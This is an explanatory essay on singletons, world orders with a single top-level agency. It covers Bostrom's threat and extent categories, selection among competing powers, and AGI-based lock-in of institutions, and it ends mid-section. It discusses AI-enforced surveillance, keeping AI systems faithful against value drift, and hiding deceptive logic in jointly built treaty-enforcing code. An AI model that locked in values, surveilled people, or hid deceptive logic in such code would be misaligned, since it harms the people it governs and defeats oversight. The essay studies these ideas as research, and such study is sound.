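# Types of Singleton: Security Against Internal and External Threats, and Extent in Space

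## What a singleton is and how the three kinds differ

In writing on the long-term future, a singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), taking the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The agency's powers would include preventing "any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

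Technically Exists' *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018) explains "highest level" by the way agencies combine into larger ones, as cells combine into an animal. A highest-level agency is one that belongs to no larger agency. In a singleton there is only one such agency, and everyone else is part of it. The post places a "replicator world" at the opposite extreme, with many highest-level agencies that each aim only to reproduce themselves and share no government or even an economy. Today's world of states lies somewhere between these extremes.

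A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also includes a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, and a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) also counts a stable alliance of leading powers.

Bostrom's oddest example has no government. It is a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check easily enough who complies, outsiders gain by joining, so the code could spread to everybody. If it is also detailed enough to produce coordinated action across world society, Bostrom counts it as a singleton. He says the same of a world in which all advanced cultures happen to arrive at the same basic values. This is a very loose sense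 of "agency". Pablo, in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, asks only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". A stricter definition probably couldn't cover both a dictator and a set of shared morals.

A singleton does not have to be monolithic either. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose people pursue quite different ends, and he allows that the inhabitants or their representatives might set its goals. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. It might even promote diversity deliberately. But singletons are not necessarily benign. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out in *Singleton*, an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki, that a singleton need not support a civilisation at all and might destroy the existing one on coming to power.

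According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everybody would do better under a common rule but nobody gains by following it alone. He lists four that he thinks matter most. A singleton could stop arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. It could stop a race to colonise space, which the economist Robin Hanson's modelling suggests would use up resources that nobody yet owns. It could keep one state or clique from using a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess the rest. And it could change which traits are advantageous, so that its population does not evolve towards a dreadful outcome, the subject of the 2004 paper.

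One disadvantage of a singleton, in Bostrom's words, is that "All the eggs are in one basket." In a world of many states, a country with a ruinous economic system falls behind. Its people emigrate, its neighbours may intervene, foreign inventions reach it, and the example of better-run societies encourages reformers. A bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it in these ways, although a good one might partly make up for this by keeping a variety of societies inside itself. Bostrom also mentions extra layers of bureaucracy and the dangers of creating a singleton by force when others have the power to resist, though trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

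The number of advantages a singleton gains depends on how far its control extends. For example, a government of one planet can end arms races on that planet, but it can't end a race to colonize space if independent colonies are also competing.

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. His main evidence is the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies. He expects surveillance, lie detection, mind control, better communication and artificial intelligence to advance this trend, though cryptography might hinder singletons that rely on strong central control. A catastrophe could also speed up the trend, as two world wars sped up the creation of the League of Nations and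 the United Nations. The trend seems weak evidence for such a large claim, because every step took place on one planet and none has yet produced a single agency at the top.

He adds that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if its security technology can keep internal challenges from emerging. He does not mention external challenges in that passage.

### Threats from inside and threats from outside

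An internal threat arises inside the order and could end its supremacy or change its aims. A mutinous army is one example. Slower threats include value drift, which is a gradual change in what the order pursues, and the spread of dissenting groups that grow faster than everyone else. An external threat arises outside the order's control, such as a rival power or an armed alien civilisation. An internal threat can become an external one. For example, a settlement on Mars that plots secession is an internal threat, but if it succeeds it becomes an external one, and the order may no longer be a singleton.

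This notion is wider than Bostrom's because it counts changes of aim, while his first power covers only existence and supremacy. Under his wording, an order that stayed supreme for a million years would remain a singleton throughout, even if its values turned into something its founders would loathe.

Brian Tomasik illustrates internal security with a golf ball in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* A ball that wanders over a course for long enough may drop into a hole, where it stays until an outside force knocks it out or someone destroys the course. A civilisation's goals might settle in the same way, so that once it has robustly secured them, nothing inside it changes them. An order with perfect internal control but no control over anything outside it is in roughly the ball's position, because an external force could still overturn it.

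Tomasik leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve. If a society's goals emerge from many interacting parts, there is no single place to lock them in, and even a world government's values would shift as the society it governed changed. But he thinks permanent conformity is more likely in a digital society than it was in the past, because a government there might edit rebellious impulses out of its subjects' code and run cheap, constant surveillance.

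A flat denial that any order could prevent all internal threats comes from Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a magazine essay. Its argument has roughly three steps:

1. Any political order rests on a simplified picture of the world, and its own success changes the world until the picture no longer fits. The essay's example is the American idea of liberty, clear in the eighteenth century and muddled now.
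2. A large order needs specialised parts (intelligence services, military branches, industries, big cities), and their practical interests conflict even where they agree on ultimate values.
3. What makes such parts cooperate is an enemy outside. A hegemon has no credible one, so each faction turns to gaining ground on the others.

Hence the essay's verdict: "Taking over the world is fatal."

The last step matters most for sorting singletons because it connects the two kinds of threat. If it is right, an order that removes its external threats makes its internal ones worse. But the evidence comes mostly from human minds and human states, and an order with far better surveillance might not behave like either. The Palladium essay also appeals to theorems by Gödel, Löb and Tarski on what a formal system can prove or define about itself. It calls the connection suggestive, and it is no more than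 that, because the theorems are not about how long a government can last. Bostrom also requires less unity than the essay attacks. In his account, a singleton's inhabitants can quarrel as much as they like, so long as the agency at the top can keep their quarrels from toppling it. Whether any agency could do this indefinitely is unsettled, and his own claim of perpetual stability is conditional.

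A different objection concerns threats that nobody could prevent. In Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), the same blogger defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though it may be able to buy time. A *universal* inevitable threat is one that does this to every possible agency. The candidates are mostly ways for the universe to end:

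- heat death, a state of maximum entropy in which no information processing can go on;
- the Big Rip, in which accelerating expansion tears everything into particles and radiation;
- the Big Crunch, a collapse into a singularity, with or without a new Big Bang afterwards;
- the exhaustion of some resource that all agencies need;
- false vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at the speed of light and may destroy whatever it meets.

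If even one of these threats is real, no agency has the first power as Bostrom worded it, and strictly speaking there can be no singletons. This objection to the wording is fair, but it is easily met by reading the power as covering only threats that some course of action could avert. Heat death and natural vacuum decay would then not count. A vacuum decay that a reckless neighbour could trigger would still count, because an order with control over the neighbour could have stopped it.

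### Three kinds of order

One can sort orders by which of these threats they can prevent and by how much space they fill. This division is a way to arrange cases, and Bostrom does not draw it himself.

| Kind | Threats it can prevent | Extent | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only singleton | Internal threats; it has no assured defence against outsiders | Part of the universe, perhaps one planet | A world government that could not stop a fleet from another star |
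| Internal-and-external singleton | Both kinds | Part of the universe | An order of a few hundred stars that no neighbour could conquer |
| Universe-wide singleton | Internal threats; no outsider remains within its reach | All the space it could reach | An order that has settled every galaxy its ships could get to |

The internal-only singleton in the first row does not fit Bostrom's definition well. He requires a singleton to be able to prevent external threats as well as internal ones, and he says explicitly that a terrestrial world government would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth. An internal-only order therefore meets his definition only when nobody else is within reach. For example, a world government alone in its part of the galaxy is a singleton, but it would stop being one if an independent colony appeared on Mars, even if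 the government itself had not changed. Calling it an "internal-only singleton" would then be a loose use of the term, meaning an order that can prevent internal threats but not external ones.

The second row is awkward too. Read literally, Bostrom's remark about colonies rules out any order with an independent neighbour in reach, however good its defences, presumably because there would then be two agencies at the highest level. On a looser reading, the colonies are only an example of a threat, and an order whose neighbours could never hurt it still qualifies. Only the looser reading allows a singleton to share its region of space with others. The phrase "a single decision-making agency" supports the literal reading, but the first power supports the looser one.

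### Safety by strength and safety by isolation

It is unclear whether even a world government with no external rivals has the *ability* to prevent external threats. In ordinary speech, someone has an ability if they would show it if the occasion arose, and this government might lose to its first invader. Bostrom's two papers state the requirement differently. The note on singletons requires a capacity to prevent threats, while the 2004 paper says that an order assured of stability would have to "lack external competitors". The second condition depends on the order's surroundings, so a very weak order could meet it.

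So an order may be safe from outsiders by strength, because it could defeat or deter them, or by isolation, because they cannot reach it. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart for causal contact, meaning that nothing one of them did, not even sending a signal, could affect another. Isolation would then protect even a singleton far weaker than the rest.

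The threefold division combines two questions, what an order can prevent and how far it extends, and the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. A small order with poor weapons may be safe from external threats if it sits in an empty region. A vast one may be insecure at its edge if another power is expanding towards it, because size does not determine whether it can hold the border. A universe-wide singleton has the same sort of external safety as an isolated planet, since neither has anyone within reach. The planet has this safety by luck, while the singleton has it because it has filled its surroundings.

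A drawback of isolation is that it depends on facts an order does not control and may not know. Bostrom (2024), in the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that entities far more powerful than humanity probably exist somewhere, perhaps in other universes. If intelligent life is sparse, he writes, there may be regions that none of them can physically reach. But actors outside their control in one phase of life may come under it in a later one, for instance when a lesser civilisation meets a more advanced one from another star. Whether one civilisation is within reach of another can therefore change over time. Reach can also run in only one direction, since a people who cannot leave their own planet may be within reach of a civilisation that can cross a galaxy. A world government might not know whether it was a singleton, because a civilisation able to reach it could exist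 beyond the range of its telescopes.

How worrying this is depends on how common other civilisations are. According to the same draft, it is "very far from certain", and arguably not even likely, that the currently observable universe contains any. Cosmic expansion also protects isolated civilisations by carrying distant regions permanently out of reach. Humanity's descendants might therefore never meet another civilisation.

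If a planet with a world government encounters another civilisation, much of what that government achieved would have to be done again. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks what could keep competition from pushing the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He finds three possibilities: a world government that bans advantageous but unwanted practices, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that local authorities can ignore their competitors. In the third case, small units are safe through their own strength and there is no singleton. In a footnote, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the observation that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet, and he sets it aside only to keep the paper's scope manageable. In such a meeting, a planet's government becomes one of at least two competitors.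 Its control over its own population would not restrain the newcomer, so it would need either defences that the newcomer could not overcome or an agreement that both sides had reason to keep.

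## A society that controls its own evolution while rivals remain

A government with rivals can still control its own population closely, and it might use that control to decide what kinds of minds flourish there in the far future. Bostrom argues in his 2004 paper that this fails in the long run, however well the government does it, because rivals that don't control their own evolution will overtake it.

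Bostrom argues that people can't assume evolution will continue in a good direction just because it has led from simple cells to consciousness, language and science. He calls that assumption Panglossian. The past progress may have been luck. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would still find themselves on one of the others, with a long run of successes behind them. Even a dependable trend can end, though Bostrom doesn't predict that this one will. He describes two futures in which technology and complexity keep advancing while everything people value disappears, and he sees no strong reason for or against expecting evolution to lead there by default.

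### Two futures that almost nobody would choose

The first future, the "mindless outsourcers", depends on uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Uploads can copy themselves. Engineers later learn to isolate individual mental faculties and connect faculties from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they work together better. An upload might then rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself. It might do the same for language, and eventually for decisions about its own life, which a hired executive module could make after scanning its goals. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient, so the outsourcers displace them over time, which could leave a rich, busy economy with nobody conscious in it.

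This happens only if the most efficient arrangement of modules differs from a human-like mind. Bostrom grants that it may not, because a mathematics module might work only with a language module fitted to it, and both only with a matching executive. Bundles of roughly human size would then survive. But he sees no reason to be confident of that, since the human design may be best only under the constraints of human neurology. He objects to the outcome because the machines would feel nothing and so no one would benefit from the wealth, not because machines would replace biological humans.

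In the second future, "all work and no fun", agents stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. People's taste for humour, love, games, art and friendship helped their ancestors reproduce. A future economy might instead reward endless drudgery, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom argues that the survival of pleasures such as parties through human evolution so far does not show that they will last, because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Their inherited wishes no longer fit the conditions they live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Some groups already come closer to the maximum, such as the Hutterites, a religious sect opposed to birth control whose women have nine children on average. Human reproduction is also slow. An upload population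 could double in days or less, and no welfare programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income could keep up with it. Even if a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while an unrestrained population of copies would grow exponentially. Average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving little to spend on hobbies or parties.

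Bostrom also considers whether play might survive as display. A peacock's tail is useful because only a fit bird can maintain one, and poetry or dancing may work similarly. He doubts that much play would survive this way. Uploads may reproduce asexually, auditors could certify someone's abilities using fewer resources than a display would, and many displays are worthless anyway, such as the potlatches of the Kwakiutl, at which competing chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

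### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and hobbyist interests *eudaemonic agents*, from the Greek for flourishing. Fitter types could outcompete them in two senses. The fitter types might gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, until the latter die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of population and wealth keeps falling.

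Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fitter types would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. How bad this is depends on one's ethics. Someone who thinks that ten billion flourishing people are enough, whatever fills the rest of the universe, could be fairly untroubled by the eudaemonic agents' shrinking share. But Bostrom doubts that this shrinking minority could keep its property forever.

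### Two remedies and a tax code

He sees only two possible solutions. A society could prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or it could change the conditions of success so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest, at least in some niche.

A society could try to prevent new types from arising. Error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes negligible, and an upload can check a copy against the original before running it. But new types also arise through learning, growing up, enhancement, new ideas and unforeseen combinations of modules. To rule all that out, a society might have to ban experiment and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Prevention also wouldn't deal with types that already exist. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. If they are in the founding population, their descendants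 will come to dominate it even if no new type ever appears, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He still supports prevention as an auxiliary measure, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

That leaves the second remedy, changing the rules that determine who proliferates, which he calls modifying the fitness function. Laws and institutions already do this. They needn't favour eudaemonic agents in every niche, because many other agents are harmless or useful. For instance, non-sentient robots that own property could reduce eudaemonic agents' share of wealth but still leave them richer in absolute terms.

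The crudest tool is a ban on outsourcing, which would be expensive because, by assumption, outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. Bostrom prefers a tax on outsourcing and a subsidy for eudaemonic agents. Businesses would then outsource only where the gains were greatest, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

An economist might ask why anyone should subsidise them at all. If people value eudaemonic living, they can spend their own money on it. Bostrom has three doubts about leaving this to the market:

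- **Theft.** Property rights may not hold. Very powerful non-eudaemonic agents could seize what others own, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Theft could go the other way too, but he expects the less productive side to lose on balance.
- **Changing preferences.** Eudaemonic agents might change their minds over the ages, or have descendants who don't share their tastes. Unless as many agents cross over in the other direction, the eudaemonic population drains away.
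- **Free riding.** A million people may all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, but each can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference. So each spends the money on something else.

For the second problem, he suggests a *safety pact*, in which an agent gives trusted others the power to reverse its self-modifications if they judge that its earlier self would have disapproved of them. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to do this. The pact is interesting mainly because it needs no government, though it would not help with theft or free riding.

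### Selection among powers

Suppose a government adopts the taxes and subsidies, and they work. According to Bostrom, this still isn't enough if the government is only a local power, because selection then reappears one level up, among the powers themselves. He makes the argument in a few sentences. It seems to need four premises:

1. Supporting eudaemonic activity costs output, so a power that does it grows more slowly than it could.
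2. At least one rival doesn't bear this cost and puts the difference into growth.
3. No authority above the powers can tax or restrain that rival.
4. The difference in growth lasts long enough to compound.

If all four premises hold, the eudaemonic power's share of world output falls towards zero. Bostrom concludes more broadly that such powers would become marginal or extinct, or would have to give up their policies. The last two outcomes need a fifth premise, that a much richer rival is able and willing to take what the poorer power has, or to threaten it.

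Something roughly similar happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering, as Assadi describes. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Over thousands of years nearly everybody became a farmer, although most people probably wouldn't have chosen it. A foraging band with perfect control over its own members could have done little to stop this.

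The speed of the process depends on the difference in growth rates. Bostrom gives no figures, so the following numbers are purely an illustration. Let a eudaemonic power start with a share $s_0$ of world output and grow at rate $g$, while its rivals grow at a faster rate $r$. With continuous growth, its share after $t$ years is

$$s(t)=\frac{s_0}{s_0+(1-s_0)\,e^{(r-g)t}}$$

and the time it takes to fall to a given share $s$ is

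$$t=\frac{1}{r-g}\,\ln\left(\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}\right)$$

If a power starts with 90% of world output and grows at 2% a year while its rivals grow at 3%, its share falls to half after 100 × ln 9, or about 220 years, and to 1% after 100 × ln 891, or about 680 years. (With annual compounding, the figures are about 225 and 696.) A bigger lead doesn't help much, since starting at 99% only postpones the halfway point to about 460 years.

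The power keeps getting richer as its share shrinks. Its output is about 80 times its starting level when its share reaches half, and about 800,000 times that level when its share reaches 1%. The example therefore doesn't show the power going extinct, which would take something more, such as an invasion.

The decline in this example takes several centuries, but Bostrom warns that the long run could be quite short in a world of uploads. If the growth rates were daily instead of annual, the power would fall from 90% to 1% in under two years. Growth of 3% a day means doubling about every 23 days, and he thinks an upload population could double faster than that.

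The effects might also arrive well before any rival catches up. A eudaemonic power can make the same calculation, see where it is heading and cut its eudaemonic spending now. If every power does this, their shares may hardly change and none conquers another, but the art and leisure still disappear. Foresight could also help, since a power that sees the race coming has a reason to propose an agreement while it is still strong.

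The fourth premise requires the powers to differ in the same way for a very long time, but real states don't hold their policies steady for 220 years. In *The Future of Darwinism*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares states to organisms but notes that cells carry out instructions in their shared DNA, whereas internal conflicts drive what a state does. A rival that maximises growth under one government may spend its resources on opera houses under the next. The eudaemonic power can keep its policy fixed because, by hypothesis, it controls its own development, but selection among powers will be weak if different rivals are ruthless at different times.

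Selection does look weak at present. Assadi notes that many practices that seem to be competitive handicaps are widespread. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. He gives two reasons why selection may not stay weak. Income per head is now far above subsistence, but it can't grow forever if a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, and population might later catch up. Technology is also changing too fast for any one set of institutions to win out, but if it ever stops changing, selection will have time to work.

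### If property rights hold

In the example, secure property rights would let the eudaemonic power keep its 800,000-fold gain, but it would lose the chance to claim the many resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay on economic dominance, notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A power could therefore keep all its land and still end up with a negligible share of the solar system. Bostrom similarly writes in a footnote that eudaemonic agents might claim some new territory, but that the more efficient types would eventually get there first.

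A power that is ahead at the start could avoid this by claiming resources early. According to Forethought, a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by taking resources in space in proportion to its output. Otherwise, it would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. In the illustration, a eudaemonic power would secure 90% of the sun's energy if it acted in the first year, but only 1% if it acted in year 680. With 90%, it would be in a strong position whatever happened to growth rates later, because output would eventually depend on resources.

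It is harder to see who would enforce property rights between powers, since under the third premise no authority stands above them. Each power would have to defend its own holdings, or the powers would have to agree among themselves. Assadi's example of a group defending its own holdings is the Andaman Islanders, who kept their foraging life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Their safety ended when navigation improved.

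### If alliances can be permanent

In a section headed "Detour", Bostrom tests the argument against the possibility of open war over resources. He isn't sure that the less efficient type would lose and die out, as ecology suggests it would, because these agents, unlike plants and animals, can form strategic alliances. Mixed coalitions would probably form, rather than the eudaemonic agents fighting all the others, and each coalition would bid for the support of uncommitted agents.

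Human coalitions tend to drop their weaker members after a victory. More advanced agents might be able to make permanent commitments and prove them, perhaps by scanning one another's minds and controlling their own motivation. Some eudaemonic agents might then make a good bargain with the coalition that eventually wins. It could not abandon them afterwards, so their security could last forever. Bostrom considers this route risky and expects it to involve arms spending, casualties and much lost cooperation. He also has to assume that nobody uses a doomsday weapon.

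The bargain they get presumably depends on what they can offer. A power with 90% of world output would be a welcome ally in almost any coalition, but one with 1% might get very little. A declining share of output therefore weakens their bargaining position even before it threatens anyone's survival.

The idea also depends on commitments that sovereign states can't make today. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting, but the first country, now stronger, might come back with new demands. He discusses two possible fixes. The parties could place large sums in escrow, which they would forfeit if they cheated, or they could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement by themselves. But joint construction gives each side a chance to hide something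 in the design. In a 2015 programming contest on a disarmament scenario, the winner wrote innocent-looking inspection code that could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine warhead. Assadi concludes that it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

If it does, and the winning alliance lasts, Bostrom says the alliance would be a kind of singleton, since it could enforce basic laws on all its members. This broad definition makes his thesis that "only a singleton could control evolution" weaker than it sounds. Several powers that reliably limited their own competition would probably also count as a singleton, and so would confirm the thesis instead of refuting it. Assadi gives modest but real examples of coordination without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into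 numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one each day, and they policed the system themselves. States also managed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a world government to compel them. Whether to call a much stronger arrangement of this sort a singleton is mostly a matter of words, but it is a mistake to read Bostrom as arguing for a world state.

### If eudaemonic life costs little growth

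The argument depends heavily on the first premise, because the time a power takes to fall to any given share is inversely proportional to the gap in growth rates. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, the share of the power in the illustration takes about 2,200 years to fall to 50% and 6,800 to fall to 1%, and with no gap it never changes.

Bostrom allows that some policies might happen to maximise productivity, but he says they could not also favour eudaemonic activities. That seems right for policies that strictly maximise productivity, but one that falls only slightly short would be selected against very slowly. Happiness may even be useful at work. Assadi's list of traits that competition might produce in digital minds includes both more joy in their work and more fear of underperforming, and nobody knows which would prevail. Slower powers can also copy inventions. Forethought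 gives the example of Japan and China in the twentieth century, which grew faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. A eudaemonic power that left some of the research to its rivals might therefore lose less ground than one would expect from its own budget.

The argument also depends on growth rates being independent of size. Forethought considers a world in which AI can do all cognitive and physical work. Output could then pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and growth might get faster as an economy got bigger. In Forethought's simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output, so $Y(t)=Y_0/(1-kY_0t)$, where $Y_0$ is initial output and $k$ is a constant. A power with 90% of the world's output would start out growing nine times as fast as a bloc of everyone else. It could give up four-fifths of that growth for art and leisure and still increase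 its share. A power with less than half of world output would grow more slowly than the others if they traded as one bloc. All of this is very uncertain. Most economists don't expect such an acceleration, and Forethought thinks that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop them copying its technology.

A power might also compete now and enjoy itself later. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the idea that a slide into cutthroat competition is inevitable "essentially mistaken". His main argument, quoted in the forum question *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?*, is that natural selection favours patience, and that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who today care about what happens then. On this view, a patient eudaemonic power would match its rivals' investment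 and put off most of its eudaemonic spending until it was safe.

But a power can be patient in pursuing any goal, including its own expansion. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a reply on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, replaces Christiano's "altruists" with "longtermists", because one of his premises would otherwise be much less plausible. It then disputes all three of his premises and concludes that people should be deeply uncertain. Waiting also fails if no power is ever safe from its rivals. The eudaemonic power then keeps investing for ever, and its behaviour is hard to tell apart from that of the growth-maximisers it set out to resist.

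### The singleton's exemption

A singleton can maintain the taxes and subsidies because no one outside it benefits when it grows more slowly than it could. As Bostrom puts it, there would be "no higher level at which evolutionary selection could gain foothold". He proposes that it keep a separate tax code for eudaemonic agents and perhaps ban the most dangerous types. It could still permit novelty and experiment, since it could step in later if something turned out badly.

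The exemption depends entirely on the assumption that a singleton has no external competitors, not on how well it governs. An order that could prevent every internal threat but still had rivals within reach would count as a local power in this argument, and its subsidies would weaken it against those rivals, as they would weaken any other state. So an internal-only singleton can protect its eudaemonic agents in the long run only if it happens to have no rivals, or if one of the argument's premises is false.

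A singleton could spend its surplus on philosophy and friendship, or on monuments to a dictator, and no rival would punish either choice. Bostrom admits that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny, but treats what to do about this now as a separate question. The freedom from rivals also lasts only as long as the singleton does, and selection among powers would start again if it broke up. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up into competing states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

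## An institution kept stable by AI for millions of years

A singleton can shelter its eudaemonic agents only while it lasts, and Bostrom doesn't explain in detail what would make one last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest account of how people might keep one stable. It relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A year earlier, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky had listed stability over billions of years among the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century. He had no in-depth technical report to support the idea, only informal notes by Riedel, a physicist.

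The 2022 paper makes three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve very detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently and faithfully until something external stopped them or the values themselves called for stopping.
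3. Such an institution could keep pursuing its aims for millions of years at least, and possibly for trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to repel external threats.

The authors argue that such stability is feasible, but say little about whether anyone would choose it. They think their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid, but are somewhat less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could manage that while completely stagnant. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

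They define a feature of the world as becoming *locked in* at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature may still be possible to change. For example, a dictator's rule is locked in if the dictator could give up power but predictably never will. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier applied the idea to singletons, saying that an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they are stable.

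### Death, revolt and new ideas

Regimes change partly because their leaders die. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was the main cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have kept power only four years longer. So longer lives alone might not help most regimes much. AGI systems, though, would be safe from accidents and assassins as well as ageing, because copies could run in many places.

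The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of the series *Better Futures*. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army might have been a copy of him. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, since each would pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin seem especially likely to do so. The risk of conflict is one reason Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI systems to be easier to control than emulated people.

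Regimes also fall to revolts. Some revolts succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which couldn't happen if loyal AI systems did those jobs. Others succeed even though the regime's supporters fight back. According to the paper, an institution could deal with these through overwhelming strength and surveillance. If it had far more loyal AI systems than there were people, it could assign one to watch each person all the time.

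The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of using AI to watch everyone. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Within a decade, the cost would fall to about the whole of 2022's output at the slower rate, or about 2% of it at the faster rate.

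The authors suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would have to stop people from acquiring military power that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it didn't govern. It might also have to suppress some ideas, though they think this unlikely. MacAskill suggests in his essay that a regime that could design its citizens' preferences might need no surveillance, because they would sincerely support it.

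New technology can change values gradually. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this kind of change to end once a civilisation has invented everything important. They also doubt that any invention before then would help one set of values so much that a powerless faction could overthrow a dominant one.

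They do mention a case in which an institution's own aims conflict. Suppose it wants to stay in power, obey its population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of the three aims, however many loyal machines it has.

### Storing the founders' aims

An institution can also change because later generations no longer know what its founders meant. Written records help, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. Founders with AGI could store minds instead of texts, such as emulations of themselves or AI systems that had spent a long time learning from them how to handle difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to questioning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the US Constitution.

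Digital error correction would keep the stored minds intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each piece of data and go by the majority. If each of $n$ copies (an odd number) has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For example, suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks. The majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, the majority of five about once in 100,000, and the majority of eleven about once in 2 billion. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with less storage.

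The same approach works for computation. A system can split a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. To keep the error rate constant over $w$ operations, the total work has to grow in proportion to $w\log w$ instead of $w$. The redundancy needed for each operation therefore grows slowly, only doubling when the number of operations goes from a trillion to a trillion trillion.

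The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre can destroy every copy in it, so the institution would spread its copies across the Earth, and later across other planets, and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

### Keeping the AI systems faithful

Error correction protects the record of the founders' aims, but it doesn't guarantee that the systems acting on it will continue to share those aims. The first difficulty is *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem, but argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be good enough. Because the institution could ban unaligned competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods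 to inspect its own systems. The founders might also accept a close match to their values, especially if the alternative was to hand power to one human generation after another.

The second difficulty is drift. AI systems have to learn about the world to act competently in it, and if their values aren't cleanly separate from the rest of their thinking, learning might change those values too. The authors' basic remedy is to give the most power to the systems that have changed the least:

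- For an important decision, the institution restarts several copies of the original system and tells them only what they need to know. It presents the evidence to each copy in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, something has gone wrong.
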